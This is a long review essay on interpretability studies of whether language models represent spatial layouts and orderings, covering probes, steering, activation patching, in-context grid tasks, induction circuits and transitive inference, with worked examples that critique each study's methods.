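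A cosine of 0.40 means that the sum accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the diagonal's vector. Some mismatch is normal, because hidden states contain a lot besides spatial relations, and a projection is a reasonable way to remove it. The trouble is that a projection fitted to a few averages can create the pattern the researchers were looking for. Suppose the vectors for four relations have nothing to do with each other, so that all of them are at right angles. The first coordinate after projection is the first number minus the second, and the second coordinate is the third number minus the fourth:

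```
          before           after
above     (1, 0, 0, 0)     ( 1,  0)
below     (0, 1, 0, 0)     (-1,  0)
left      (0, 0, 1, 0)     ( 0,  1)
right     (0, 0, 0, 1)     ( 0, -1)
```

The result is a perfect compass, although no two of the original vectors were opposites. In this exact example, principal component analysis would not necessarily return these two axes. But it would if "above" differed from "below", and "left" from "right", slightly more than the vertical pair differed from the horizontal pair.

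Something similar may have happened in Qwen3 1.7B, which Tehenan and colleagues also examined. They fitted the projection to just four vectors, one for each relation. At layer 20, the score for "above" and "below" rose from 0.20 to 1.00, and the score for "left" and "right" from 0.17 to 0.98.

This doesn't fully explain why the diagonals match the sums of their parts, but the wording of the sentences might. A sentence that describes a diagonal contains both "above" and "right". If its hidden state only records that both words are present, the projection will place it between the points for "above" and "right". Testing the model on phrases that imply a direction without using the same words, such as "beneath", would help distinguish between the two explanations.

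The evidence about objects is also ambiguous. Tehenan and colleagues projected hidden states for the first object in a sentence onto a plane, where they formed clusters that matched the four basic relations with 77.5% purity. But in "The cup is above the table", the hidden state for "cup" cannot contain the relation, because "above" comes later. The clusters must therefore come from a later token or a second mention of the cup, after the model has processed the relation word.

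Finally, Tehenan and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction for a relation to the last token's hidden state, then asked where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and was much harder to steer. In a three-dimensional layout, moving an object backwards should be no harder than moving it forwards. The successes don't require a layout either, since a vector that only makes the word "left" more likely would produce the same answers.

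### Chains of relations

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen2.5 7B and one of Llama 3 8B on questions that require combining several facts from a text. In one example, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, and the question is where E is relative to A. The steps left and right cancel out, so E is directly behind A. The researchers also asked the models to follow a series of moves, rotations and reflections from a starting point, and to work out which way someone faces after several turns. The models had to choose one of four options without writing out any reasoning.

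Linear probes recovered some of the information. The best R squared for the position of one object relative to another was 0.37 in the instruction-trained Qwen model, at layer 19 of 28. It was about 0.40 in English for the final position after a series of moves, and around zero for the direction someone faced. The Qwen model's scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the end.

A probe could reach an R squared of about 0.37 just by counting words. The number of times "left" appears minus the number of times "right" appears gives a rough estimate of how far left the last object is, even if some of those words concern other objects. Under the published recipe for generating the texts, the path between the two objects uses an average of between two and three of the six or seven facts. If the relations are random and independent, the R squared of the count equals that fraction,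 about 0.4. An and colleagues don't compare their probes with such a baseline, so their scores aren't good evidence that the models had worked out positions.

The probe scores were also largely unrelated to accuracy on the task. Llama 3 8B answered only 4% of the English questions about relative position correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its R squared was 0.38. Qwen answered 49% correctly, with an R squared of 0.37. Llama may have failed to answer in the required form, but the comparison still shows that a probe can score about as well on a model that answers few questions correctly as on one that gets half of them right.

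The interventions give better evidence that something in the hidden states affects the model's answers. In the task with a series of moves, An and colleagues changed one instruction and copied middle-layer hidden states from that run into the original run. The answers shifted towards the altered path, most strongly when the states came from layers 14 to 18. Patching whole hidden states doesn't show whether the information in them is represented as propositions, a spatial layout or an image.

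They also used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the series of moves and 29% on the task about facing a direction. The second figure is puzzling because no model got more than 28% of those questions right to begin with, and the probes had found no information about direction. If the drop is relative, it would bring accuracy to about 20%, which is below chance.

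Only 12 to 18% of the features overlapped between tasks, and An and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial representations are fragmented. A layout that served all three tasks should produce more overlap. But An and colleagues trained the autoencoders on whichever layer had the best probe score for each task, so differences between the layers and between the autoencoders may explain some of the low overlap.

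### A map that is already in the prompt

A map can help an agent at every step through a maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, choosing one step at a time. The prompt showed each grid with one token per cell, marking the walls, open cells, agent and goal.

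Arghal and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the grid from hidden states at the end of the prompt. Their probes predicted what a cell contained from a hidden state and the cell's coordinates. A small neural network was right for about 70% of cells. On 11 by 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

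The design of the linear probe offers a simpler explanation. For a hidden state *h* and a cell at (*x*, *y*), its score for the goal has this form:

```
score(goal) = w · h + a x + b y + c
```

The terms with *x* and *y* are the same for every hidden state, so if the probe gives the goal a higher score at (3, 2) than at (5, 1) on one grid, it must do so on every grid. It therefore couldn't find a goal whose position varies between grids, even if the model stored the goal's coordinates linearly along two directions. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the work on Othello, would have been a fairer comparison.

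The reconstructed maps were blurry. The flexible probe usually labelled several cells around the true position as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids. Such near misses would occur if the model represented positions imprecisely. They could also come from the probe, because a small network that receives coordinates as numbers tends to give similar answers for neighbouring cells. The researchers had also repeated examples of rare cell contents during training, which encourages a probe to report the agent and the goal too often.

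After the model had written out its reasoning, map accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the model's next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the hidden states carry less information about the surroundings and more about the next action.

They also checked the model's steps against the maps that the probe reconstructed. On average, 82.5% of the steps were the best choice on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% on the real one. Of the steps that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, which could mean that the model was following an inaccurate map. But of the steps that were wrong on the reconstructed map, 61% to 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the real one, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

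The model may have got that information from the grid drawn in the prompt, since later tokens can still attend to it. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a second prompt and patched activations from that run into the first. Patching a single layer did not change the model's action in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. The model may therefore not use the map it represents at the end of the prompt.

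### Plans for drawings

In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) gave short requests for pictures to eight open-weight models trained only on text and code. The models responded with programs that draw shapes on a canvas of 24 by 24 pixels. All eight could turn an exact description of shapes and coordinates into correct code. When they had to choose the arrangement themselves, the quality of their pictures varied widely, with average scores from one of the two AI judges ranging from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5.

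In the third experiment, Nedungadi and colleagues looked for a plan before the model wrote any code. They divided the canvas into 36 blocks and calculated the fraction of repeated attempts at the same request in which each model drew something in each block. They then trained linear probes to predict these 36 fractions from the hidden states for the request alone. Many requests imply an arrangement, so they compared each probe with one given only the words of the request and how often each occurred. The probes trained on hidden states predicted better for all eight models, by an average of 0.16 in R squared.

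Two controls gave the expected results. When the researchers matched hidden states to the wrong requests, R squared was about zero. When they probed the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined any words, the result was close to the one from the words alone.

A further analysis of the two strongest large models showed what the plan left out. For each request, the researchers split a model's typical drawing into the part shared with the other seven models and the part specific to that model, which might include a habit of putting the sun on the left.

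| R squared | GLM-4 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part, from the words alone | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Shared part, from hidden states | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Specific part, from hidden states | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The specific parts were stable enough to predict, because half of a model's drawings for a request predicted the other half well. But linear probes could not predict them from the hidden states before drawing. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models start with only the general arrangement that the request implies.

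The probe's output is a small picture, but the model need not contain one. If the hidden state records only that the request is for a striped flag, the probe can learn which blocks such drawings usually fill and supply the shape itself. The comparison with the words alone rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but later layers can encode what a whole phrase describes, which word counts can't.

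To find out what happens during drawing, the researchers stopped GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B after the first shape and added the next statement from the model's own program, either unchanged or with only the digits of its coordinates changed. When the original picture was already complete at that point, moving the shape to an unused part of the canvas raised the rate at which the models drew something else from 44% to 85% for GLM and from 2.5% to 41% for Gemma. A smaller shift had a smaller effect.

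Nedungadi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models track the geometry step by step instead of following a fixed plan. The models are clearly sensitive to where the shape is. But the researchers had also predicted that a model with a plan would treat a moved shape as a mistake to correct, and drawing more is one way to correct it. Gemma tended to fill the place the shape had moved from, but GLM didn't. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the models had a plan. It also can't show that the models used the arrangement the probes had found, because it changed the program's text and not the hidden states.

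### Which of the four tests the studies ran

None of these studies set out to run the four tests of format, but some of their experiments come close:

| | Unstated relations without extra steps | Easier comparisons over larger distances | One move changes all affected relations | Later computation uses the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Not run | Not run | Not run | Partly: the model uses the contents of squares, but nobody tested their arrangement |
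| Household objects | Not run | Not run | Not run | Partly: steering changes the answer, perhaps only the word |
| Chains of relations | Partly: accuracy by number of facts | Not run | Not run | Partly: patching changes answers, but copies everything |
| Mazes | Not run | Not run | Not run | Run at single layers, with no effect |
| Drawings | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run on hidden states |

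An and colleagues came closest to running the first test. If a model chains statements together, its accuracy should fall as the chain gets longer. They found that accuracy on relative positions went up and down as they added facts, but adding facts barely lengthens the chain. With their method of generating texts, the path between the two objects averages about two steps when a text has three facts and about three steps when it has ten. Sorting the same questions by path length would be more informative.

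Their method could also support the third test. They describe pairs of texts that differ in a single relation, which moves one object and everything placed relative to it. Researchers could take the part of one text's hidden state that a position probe reads, copy only that part into the other text's hidden state, and then ask the model about every pair of objects to see whether all the affected answers change together.

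## Do models use the layouts they form while reading?

A text can imply a layout without mentioning space. If someone wanders around a city by bus and writes down the name of every stop, the list doesn't give any locations, but stops that often appear next to each other in it are probably close together. When language models read lists like this, the hidden states of the words can form a map. It is much harder to show that models can use the map for anything except continuing the list.

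### A grid hidden in a list of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then moved randomly from cell to cell, each time going up, down or sideways by one, and listed the words they landed on. Llama 3.1 8B saw only this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word on the grid counted as correct.

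To look for the grid, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 words of the list and plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The method also recovered rings and honeycombs. When the words were the days of the week, arranged in a ring in shuffled order, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

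Two scores measure how well the hidden states match the grid:

```
                       sum of || hi − hj ||² over neighbouring words
Dirichlet energy  =   -----------------------------------------------
                       sum of || hi − hj ||² over all pairs of words

distance correlation  =  correlation, over all pairs of words, between
                         || hi − hj ||  and  the steps between them on the grid
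```

A good match gives a low energy and a high correlation. The first formula includes a division because the numerator alone would be zero if every word had the same hidden state.

Suppose there are only four words, with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "car" and "drum" below them, and the hidden states are apple (0, 0), bird (1, 0), car (0, 1) and drum (1, 1). The four neighbouring pairs each have a squared distance of 1, and the two diagonal pairs each have a squared distance of 2. The energy is the neighbouring pairs' total divided by the total for all pairs, which is 4/8, or 0.5. The distance correlation is 1. Swapping the hidden states of "bird" and "drum" raises the energy to 0.75 and lowers the correlation to −0.5. If all four hidden states were equally far apart, the energy would be 0.67.

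In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure before using it. They also ran a small intervention, changing the hidden state of the last word so that its first two principal components matched those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. With three components, this rose to 68%. These directions affect how the model continues the walk, although the researchers describe the causal link as incomplete.

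### Equally good geometry, much worse answers

Continuing a walk is the easiest use of a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also use the map a little later or for a different task. They studied three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, all open-weight, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For each combination, they tried 1,000 ways of assigning words to places.

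In the first experiment, the walk appeared either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model only had to continue, or in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The second version put only a few tokens between the end of the walk and the answer. The models reliably named a valid next word in the first version but often failed in the second. The geometry can't explain the gap, because both scores were about the same in the two versions and, if anything, slightly better in the second. Making the text longer didn't help.

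The second experiment added a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it. After the walk, the model saw example pairs that followed the rule and had to complete a new one. The walk doesn't determine which way is down, because the grid could be rotated or reflected, so the model had to work out the direction from the examples.

The models did poorly in almost every test. Their best accuracy on grids was about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid. For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculate that naming any word that appeared next to the given one in the walk would be right about 50% of the time on lines and 30% on grids (33% for the 4-by-4 grid), so 40% is only slightly better.

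They give no such baseline for two-step rules, but the 4-by-4 grid allows a different shortcut. Only eight pairs of words are two cells apart vertically, and no word occurs in two of the pairs. The prompt shows six of these pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses a thirteenth. A model that guessed among the three remaining words would be right 33% of the time without any information about the grid. The score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used a layout.

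To check whether the models failed because they couldn't learn the rule from examples, the researchers replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates. Some models then scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so learning the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The same models did much better with positions written out as separate statements than with a layout they had to infer.

A further measurement suggests where the process fails. When the words appeared again in the example pairs, their hidden states matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. The model evidently didn't carry the layout over in full to these later occurrences, though the layout may still have been available, since attention heads can take information from the earlier tokens.

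### Deployable and inert representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert otherwise. It is *flexibly deployable* if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same layout can therefore be deployable when the model continues a walk but inert when the model has to apply a rule.

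This makes claims based on probes alone harder to defend. A probe measures what the hidden states contain at certain tokens, but the model may need the information at other tokens and for another purpose. With only the two geometry scores, researchers could not tell which version of the first experiment the models could do. An and colleagues' probe scores were likewise of little help in telling which model could answer the questions. Even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses the information for the task the researchers tested. Park and colleagues' experiment with principal components shows that Llama uses certain directions to continue a walk, but it doesn't show whether Llama could use them to find the word two cells below "apple".

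Lepori and colleagues inferred that the layouts are "largely inert" mainly from wrong answers, but a model that used its layout poorly would also give wrong answers. They didn't erase the layout to see whether the answers got worse.

### Writing the steps out

Reasoning models can also write down what they work out and read it again. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to four closed models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

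When the prompt described the grid explicitly, the two Gemini models got nearly everything right. They had more trouble inferring the grid from a walk. They usually mentioned a grid of the right size when asked what structure lay behind the walk, but not always, even though the marking was lenient and didn't require them to put any word in the right place. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule linked positions improved their answers but didn't make them perfect.

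It is unclear how much the written reasoning contributed. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did far better with no reasoning at all. The researchers speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states, which may have held a better layout than its written reasoning. Both models are closed, so nobody outside Google can examine their hidden states to check. A model that succeeds may have done so by writing out coordinates, a kind of text that the open-weight models also handled well.

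### Examples from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the answers of open-weight models, without any written reasoning, by showing them up to 32 complete demonstrations before the real question. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and answer. The demonstrations used the same type of grid, but the words were in different places each time. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, using up to three demonstrations that all had the same words in the same places.

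Accuracy on the two-step rule rose with the number of demonstrations in three sizes of Qwen3 and on all five types of grid tested, but the layout itself didn't improve. To measure the layout, the researchers trained a probe that reduced each word's hidden state to a few coordinates, usually two, and predicted that two words were neighbours if their coordinates were close. The probe did about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

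The researchers then erased the directions the probe had found and retrained it, repeating this for 20 rounds. Compared with erasing random directions, this lowered the right answer's probability more when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it didn't. With more demonstrations, the words in the example pairs also matched the grid more closely. Together, these results support the idea that the model already had useful information about the grid and that the demonstrations led it to use more of it.

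But Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one cause of the improvement. The model may also learn shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as choosing a word that hasn't yet appeared in the example pairs. Demonstrations from differently shaped grids helped too, which would make sense if part of the benefit came from such a shortcut. The erasing experiment doesn't show which format the model uses, because the probe could have read the same information from a list of neighbours.

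### Transitions that never appeared

A model that had only memorised the pairs of words in a walk should fail on a pair it has never seen. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested this in Gemma 2 27B with a 16-cell grid. Each cell had four words with related meanings, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moved from cell to cell, and at each stop the text showed one of the cell's four words, chosen at random.

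The researchers left some transitions out of the text. For instance, "dog" might never come directly before "bread", even though the animals' cell was next to the foods' cell and other animals did come before foods. After about 2,000 tokens, the model still favoured words from neighbouring cells when tested on these missing transitions. The difference between its scores for neighbours and non-neighbours was 2.2 standard deviations larger than early in the text, but smaller than for transitions it had seen.

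This rules out exact copying of word pairs, but the model still doesn't need a two-dimensional layout. The words in a cell have similar meanings, so their hidden states are probably similar from the start. If "cat" often comes before "bread", a model that treats "dog" much like "cat" will also predict "bread" after "dog". It needs only one fact about neighbours, that animals lead to foods. Leaving out every link between two cells would be a harder test, because the model would have to infer the connection from the rest of the grid.

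The results don't contradict Lepori and colleagues' either. Gemma was continuing the walk, which is the condition in which their models also did well.

Hosseini and colleagues mainly studied the path that hidden states take from one word to the next. They measured the angle between successive steps and found that the path became straighter as the walk went on. On an ordinary 6-by-6 grid, average straightness correlated almost perfectly with the scores for valid next words (r = 0.99). However, that correlation comes from only five text lengths, and both quantities increase with length. Random walks often turn or go back, so a straighter path isn't evidence of a grid-like arrangement. When the model answered questions after a few examples, the path through the answers didn't consistently straighten. The researchers conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of task, but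 they ran no interventions to test this.

### Can copying produce the grid?

The geometry may have a much simpler origin. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that the original task doesn't require a map. Transformers contain *induction circuits*, which continue a text by copying from earlier in it. If "bird" came after "apple" before, they predict "bird" when "apple" comes up again. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

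An induction circuit has two parts. *Previous-token heads* add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and *induction heads* use it to find what followed the current word last time. Arditi switched off heads of each kind in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
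| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Without the induction heads, the model kept its grid but lost most of its ability to continue the walk. The grid depended on the previous-token heads, and Arditi suggests that they create it as a side effect. The word before "apple" is always a neighbour of "apple", so averaging the hidden states for "apple" mixes in a little of each neighbour. Arditi imitated this by adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of mixing was enough to make the grid appear in the plot.

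The four-word example shows why. Suppose the words start with vectors that have nothing to do with each other:

```
          before           after mixing
apple     (1, 0, 0, 0)     ( 1,  ½,  ½,  0 )
bird      (0, 1, 0, 0)     ( ½,  1,  0,  ½ )
car       (0, 0, 1, 0)     ( ½,  0,  1,  ½ )
drum      (0, 0, 0, 1)     ( 0,  ½,  ½,  1 )
```

Before mixing, all pairs are equally far apart and the energy is 0.67. Afterwards, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between diagonal pairs. These distances form a perfect square, with the same energy of 0.5 and distance correlation of 1 as the earlier tidy layout. But each row is also just a list of a word's neighbours, marked with halves. Neighbour statistics alone can therefore produce the geometry, so a good score on either measure doesn't show that the model stores positions.

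The plots add little to this, because we should expect a clear picture of the grid whenever neighbours have similar hidden states. Park and colleagues proved that if hidden states have the lowest possible energy, subject to a condition that stops them from collapsing together, plotting their principal components will show the graph.

Copying would also explain Lepori and colleagues' results fairly well. An induction circuit looks up the current word. When the model continues the walk directly, that word is the last one in the walk, but after an instruction the current token is part of the formatting, so the circuit has nothing useful to look up. Copying fails on the two-step rule because the right answer never directly follows the word in the question.

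Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after a long walk, even though previous-token heads work from the first word onwards. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed from the same model the three directions that contained most of the layout. The probability on valid next words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Also switching off the two strongest previous-token heads lowered the probability further. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads help the model, not just a by-product. However, the removed directions also contain information about each word's neighbours, which copying needs.

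Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a real grasp of the structure operate side by side. In one text, they mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in separate principal components. They expected pure copying to blend the shapes together. However, they judged the separation from plots and had not yet measured it. They also patched the final hidden state from a grid text into a ring text. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including some that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid text, and the patched state may already have contained an answer copied from there.

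Another of Ransome's results suggests why a layout might be hard to use even if it is more than a list of neighbours. When the same 16 words were in different places, the grid lay along almost entirely different directions in the hidden states. If a later layer had learnt to read "two cells down" along one direction, that direction would represent something else in the next text. But Matsutani and colleagues trained single probes that worked across many prompts, so the directions can't be completely different every time.

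Words that are far apart could provide a better test. On a 4-by-4 grid, words three steps apart share no neighbours, and neither do words in opposite corners, six steps apart. One round of mixing therefore leaves both pairs at almost the same distance, whereas in a true layout the corners are further apart. Repeated mixing across layers could blur this difference, so researchers would need to compare the model with simulations of several rounds. The reported distance correlation can't distinguish mixing from a true layout because it combines near and distant pairs in one number.

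## Are orderings stored as positions on a line or worked out step by step?

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*, and it is the simplest task in which a spatial layout and a list of statements should give opposite results. Pairs that are further apart in the order should be easier to judge by comparing positions (the symbolic distance effect) but harder to judge by chaining statements.

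In a typical experiment, an animal or a person learns only neighbouring pairs from a series, such as A over B, B over C and so on up to F over G, and is then tested on items that never appeared together. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, accuracy generally increases with the number of items between the two being compared. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, a monkey named Coltrane was almost always right about pairs six places apart after one session but still made many mistakes with neighbours.

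People seem to build whole orderings too. In *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, people who had seen the same few pairs arrived at different rankings. Each ranking was consistent, and each person's brain activity patterns matched their own ranking. This suggests a layout more than a list of the pairs they had seen, because a layout has to put the items in a particular order.

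### A line inside a small transformer

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) gave the animal task to single-layer transformers with about 50,000 weights. The models learnt to compare neighbours in a series of 10, 15 or 20 items and then had to compare items further apart. Singh examined the items' *embeddings*, the vectors that enter the first layer. These are part of the weights, so this is one of the few studies to examine the weights directly.

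Before training, the embeddings had no visible order. After training on 15 items, their positions along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with the items' ranks. The models also showed a distance effect. Even when all their answers were right, the gap between their scores for the right and wrong answers grew with the distance between the items.

The models learnt the neighbouring pairs almost immediately. Later, the embeddings lined up in order and the answers about distant pairs improved, but both got worse with further training. Singh used the test questions to find the point where each model did best on the distant pairs and took all the measurements there, so the 0.96 applies only to that point. Singh also didn't test whether changing the embeddings would change the answers.

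### Why training can produce a line

The models never lined up without *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small during training. Singh explains this with a simplified model, in which a fixed direction *w* of length 1 turns each item's embedding *h* into a score:

```
score of item i:    s_i = w · h_i
training:           s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ 1   for all neighbours
weight decay:       make the sum of || h_i ||² as small as possible
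```

Any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to *w* adds to the embedding's length without changing its score. The best solution has no such parts, so all the embeddings lie on one line.

To find their spacing, we can rewrite what is left of the penalty for *N* items:

```
sum of s_i²  =  N × (average score)²  +  (1/N) × sum over all pairs of (s_j − s_i)²
```

The first term is smallest when the average is zero. In the second, items that are *k* places apart must differ by at least *k*, because the gaps between neighbours add up. The total is therefore smallest when every gap between neighbours is exactly 1. Four items get scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with a penalty of 5. Distant pairs are ordered correctly even though training never included them, and their scores differ more than neighbours' scores do.

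In Singh's plots, the items at the ends stand further out than equal spacing allows. Singh argues that the simplified model also predicts this, because an end item has only one neighbour and can move outward with little added penalty. But that contradicts the result above. Moving the two end items out to −2 and 2 raises the penalty from 5 to 8.5 with no benefit, because a gap of 1 already satisfies the training condition, however many neighbours an item has.

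A softer version of the model does stretch the ends. Real training balances errors against the size of the weights instead of enforcing a minimum gap. Suppose the model minimises the squared difference between each gap and 1, plus the sum of the squared scores. The four items then end up at about −0.57, −0.14, 0.14 and 0.57, so the outer gaps are 0.43 and the middle one is 0.29. The middle gap shrinks most because narrowing it brings all four items closer to zero, while narrowing an outer gap moves only one. The same happens with the loss function Singh used, so the stretched ends probably come from this trade-off.

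Both versions assume from the start that the model gives each item a score, so they can't explain why it does that instead of memorising pairs. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed simple networks that can do either. In these networks, the output for a pair of items is:

```
pair not in training:   r_i − r_j
pair in training:       m × (correct answer) + (1 − m) × (r_i − r_j)
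```

Here *r* is an item's rank, and *m* measures how much the network represents particular pairs rather than separate items. A network that represents only separate items has an *m* of 0 and answers every question from the ranks. A network that represents only whole pairs works like a lookup table and can't answer questions about new pairs. Most networks are in between, so they store both an ordering and a list of pairs.

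Cheng and Lippl tested this mixture by adding an exception to the ordering, such as E over C in a series that otherwise runs C, D, E. The exception creates a loop, which no line can represent. A network that uses only ranks gives the items in the loop the same rank and gets the exception wrong. Networks that combine ranks with memorised pairs can learn the exception and still order the other items, but some of them make systematic mistakes. When the researchers trained language models further on such orderings, the models made similar mistakes, which suggests that they also combined ranks with memorised pairs.

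### Digits, sizes and months

Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight language model, using the hidden states for the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits' positions along the second principal component had a correlation of about 0.81 with their numerical order. The size words were moderately well ordered, and the months had a correlation of only 0.41.

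The figure for months is no better than chance if Singh chose the best of the first three components, as in another part of the analysis. With 12 items in random positions, the best of three components has an average correlation of about 0.4. The result for digits is well above chance. Singh suggests that months fit a line badly because the calendar is circular, with December next to January. That is plausible, but a weak fit to a line isn't evidence of a circle.

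An older study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), found a similar split in behaviour. When OpenAI's GPT-3 compared pairs of animals by size, it was generally more confident when their sizes differed more, but it showed no such effect for the order of months or letters.

### Orderings that appear only in the prompt

A model can learn an ordering in its weights over thousands of training examples, but it has far less opportunity to learn one that appears only in the prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues compared the two situations in small two-layer transformers. When the same seven images always had the same order, the models inferred the order of distant pairs and showed a distance effect. Other models got a new order in every prompt, given as all the neighbouring pairs with their answers,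 and trained on questions about those pairs.

The models that got a new order each time answered questions about neighbours well, but were at chance on more distant pairs unless one item was at an end of the order. They had formed an induction circuit, which found the pair in the prompt and copied its answer. When training included distant pairs, the models learnt to infer those too, but showed no distance effect.

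Good results for the ends can produce a distance effect without a line, because distant pairs include an end item more often. In a row of seven, a model that recognises the end items and guesses otherwise would have these scores:

| Places apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 67% | 70% | 75% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Geerts and colleagues also trained transformers to predict numbers from examples of a linear rule, with a new rule in each prompt, and then tested them on orderings without further training. These models did infer the order of distant pairs and show a distance effect. The first principal component of their hidden states arranged pairs by the distance between the items, and the models had no induction circuit. A linear rule gives each item its own contribution to the answer, which works like a rank. Earlier training can therefore affect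 whether a transformer treats an ordering in the prompt as positions or as pairs to copy.

Geerts and colleagues tested whether a prompt could make large language models use a line. They told models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and to answer without reasoning. Almost every model did better with the number line, especially when the order in the prompt contradicted the real one. But the circle may have caused part of this gap by confusing the models, since going round it leads from the largest item back to the smallest. The researchers also didn't examine the models' hidden states, so we don't know whether the number-line prompt made the models represent the items on a line internally.

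### Familiar and new orderings

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim, Pavlick and Frank tested people and language models on both kinds of ordering. They call comparing stored ranks *geometric inference* and working through statements one at a time *algebraic inference*. They expected a system that can do both to use whichever takes less work. Ranking every item requires going through all the statements, which is worthwhile only if the same ordering comes up repeatedly. For a single question about a new ordering, linking just the statements that lie between the two items takes less work.

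Forty adults learnt how imaginary aliens ranked seven pictures. They practised only on pairs that were next to each other in the ranking, usually with clues on the screen, and then took two tests. With the familiar pictures and no clues, they were more accurate the further apart the pictures were in the ranking, and took about two to three seconds whatever the distance. With new pictures and a full set of clues, they were less accurate for distant pairs, and their response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 for the most distant pair. Only 22 of the 40 people showed both effects on accuracy, but 39 took longer over distant pairs when the pictures were new.

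Russin and colleagues gave similar tests to 22 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The familiar orderings were countries, US states and cities by population, animals by weight, and countries by area. For the new orderings, the prompt listed people's names in neighbouring pairs, such as "Bob > Mike", where ">" meant "is taller than". Each ordering had 11 items, and the questions used only the middle seven because some models did better near the ends.

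Four models did no better than chance on the familiar orderings. When they answered directly, 15 of the other 18 showed a distance effect for familiar orderings and the reverse effect for new ones. Russin and colleagues then let the models reason and measured how much text each needed to come close to its best accuracy. They could estimate this for 19 models, and 18 of those needed more text for new orderings than for familiar ones, and more for distant pairs than for close ones.

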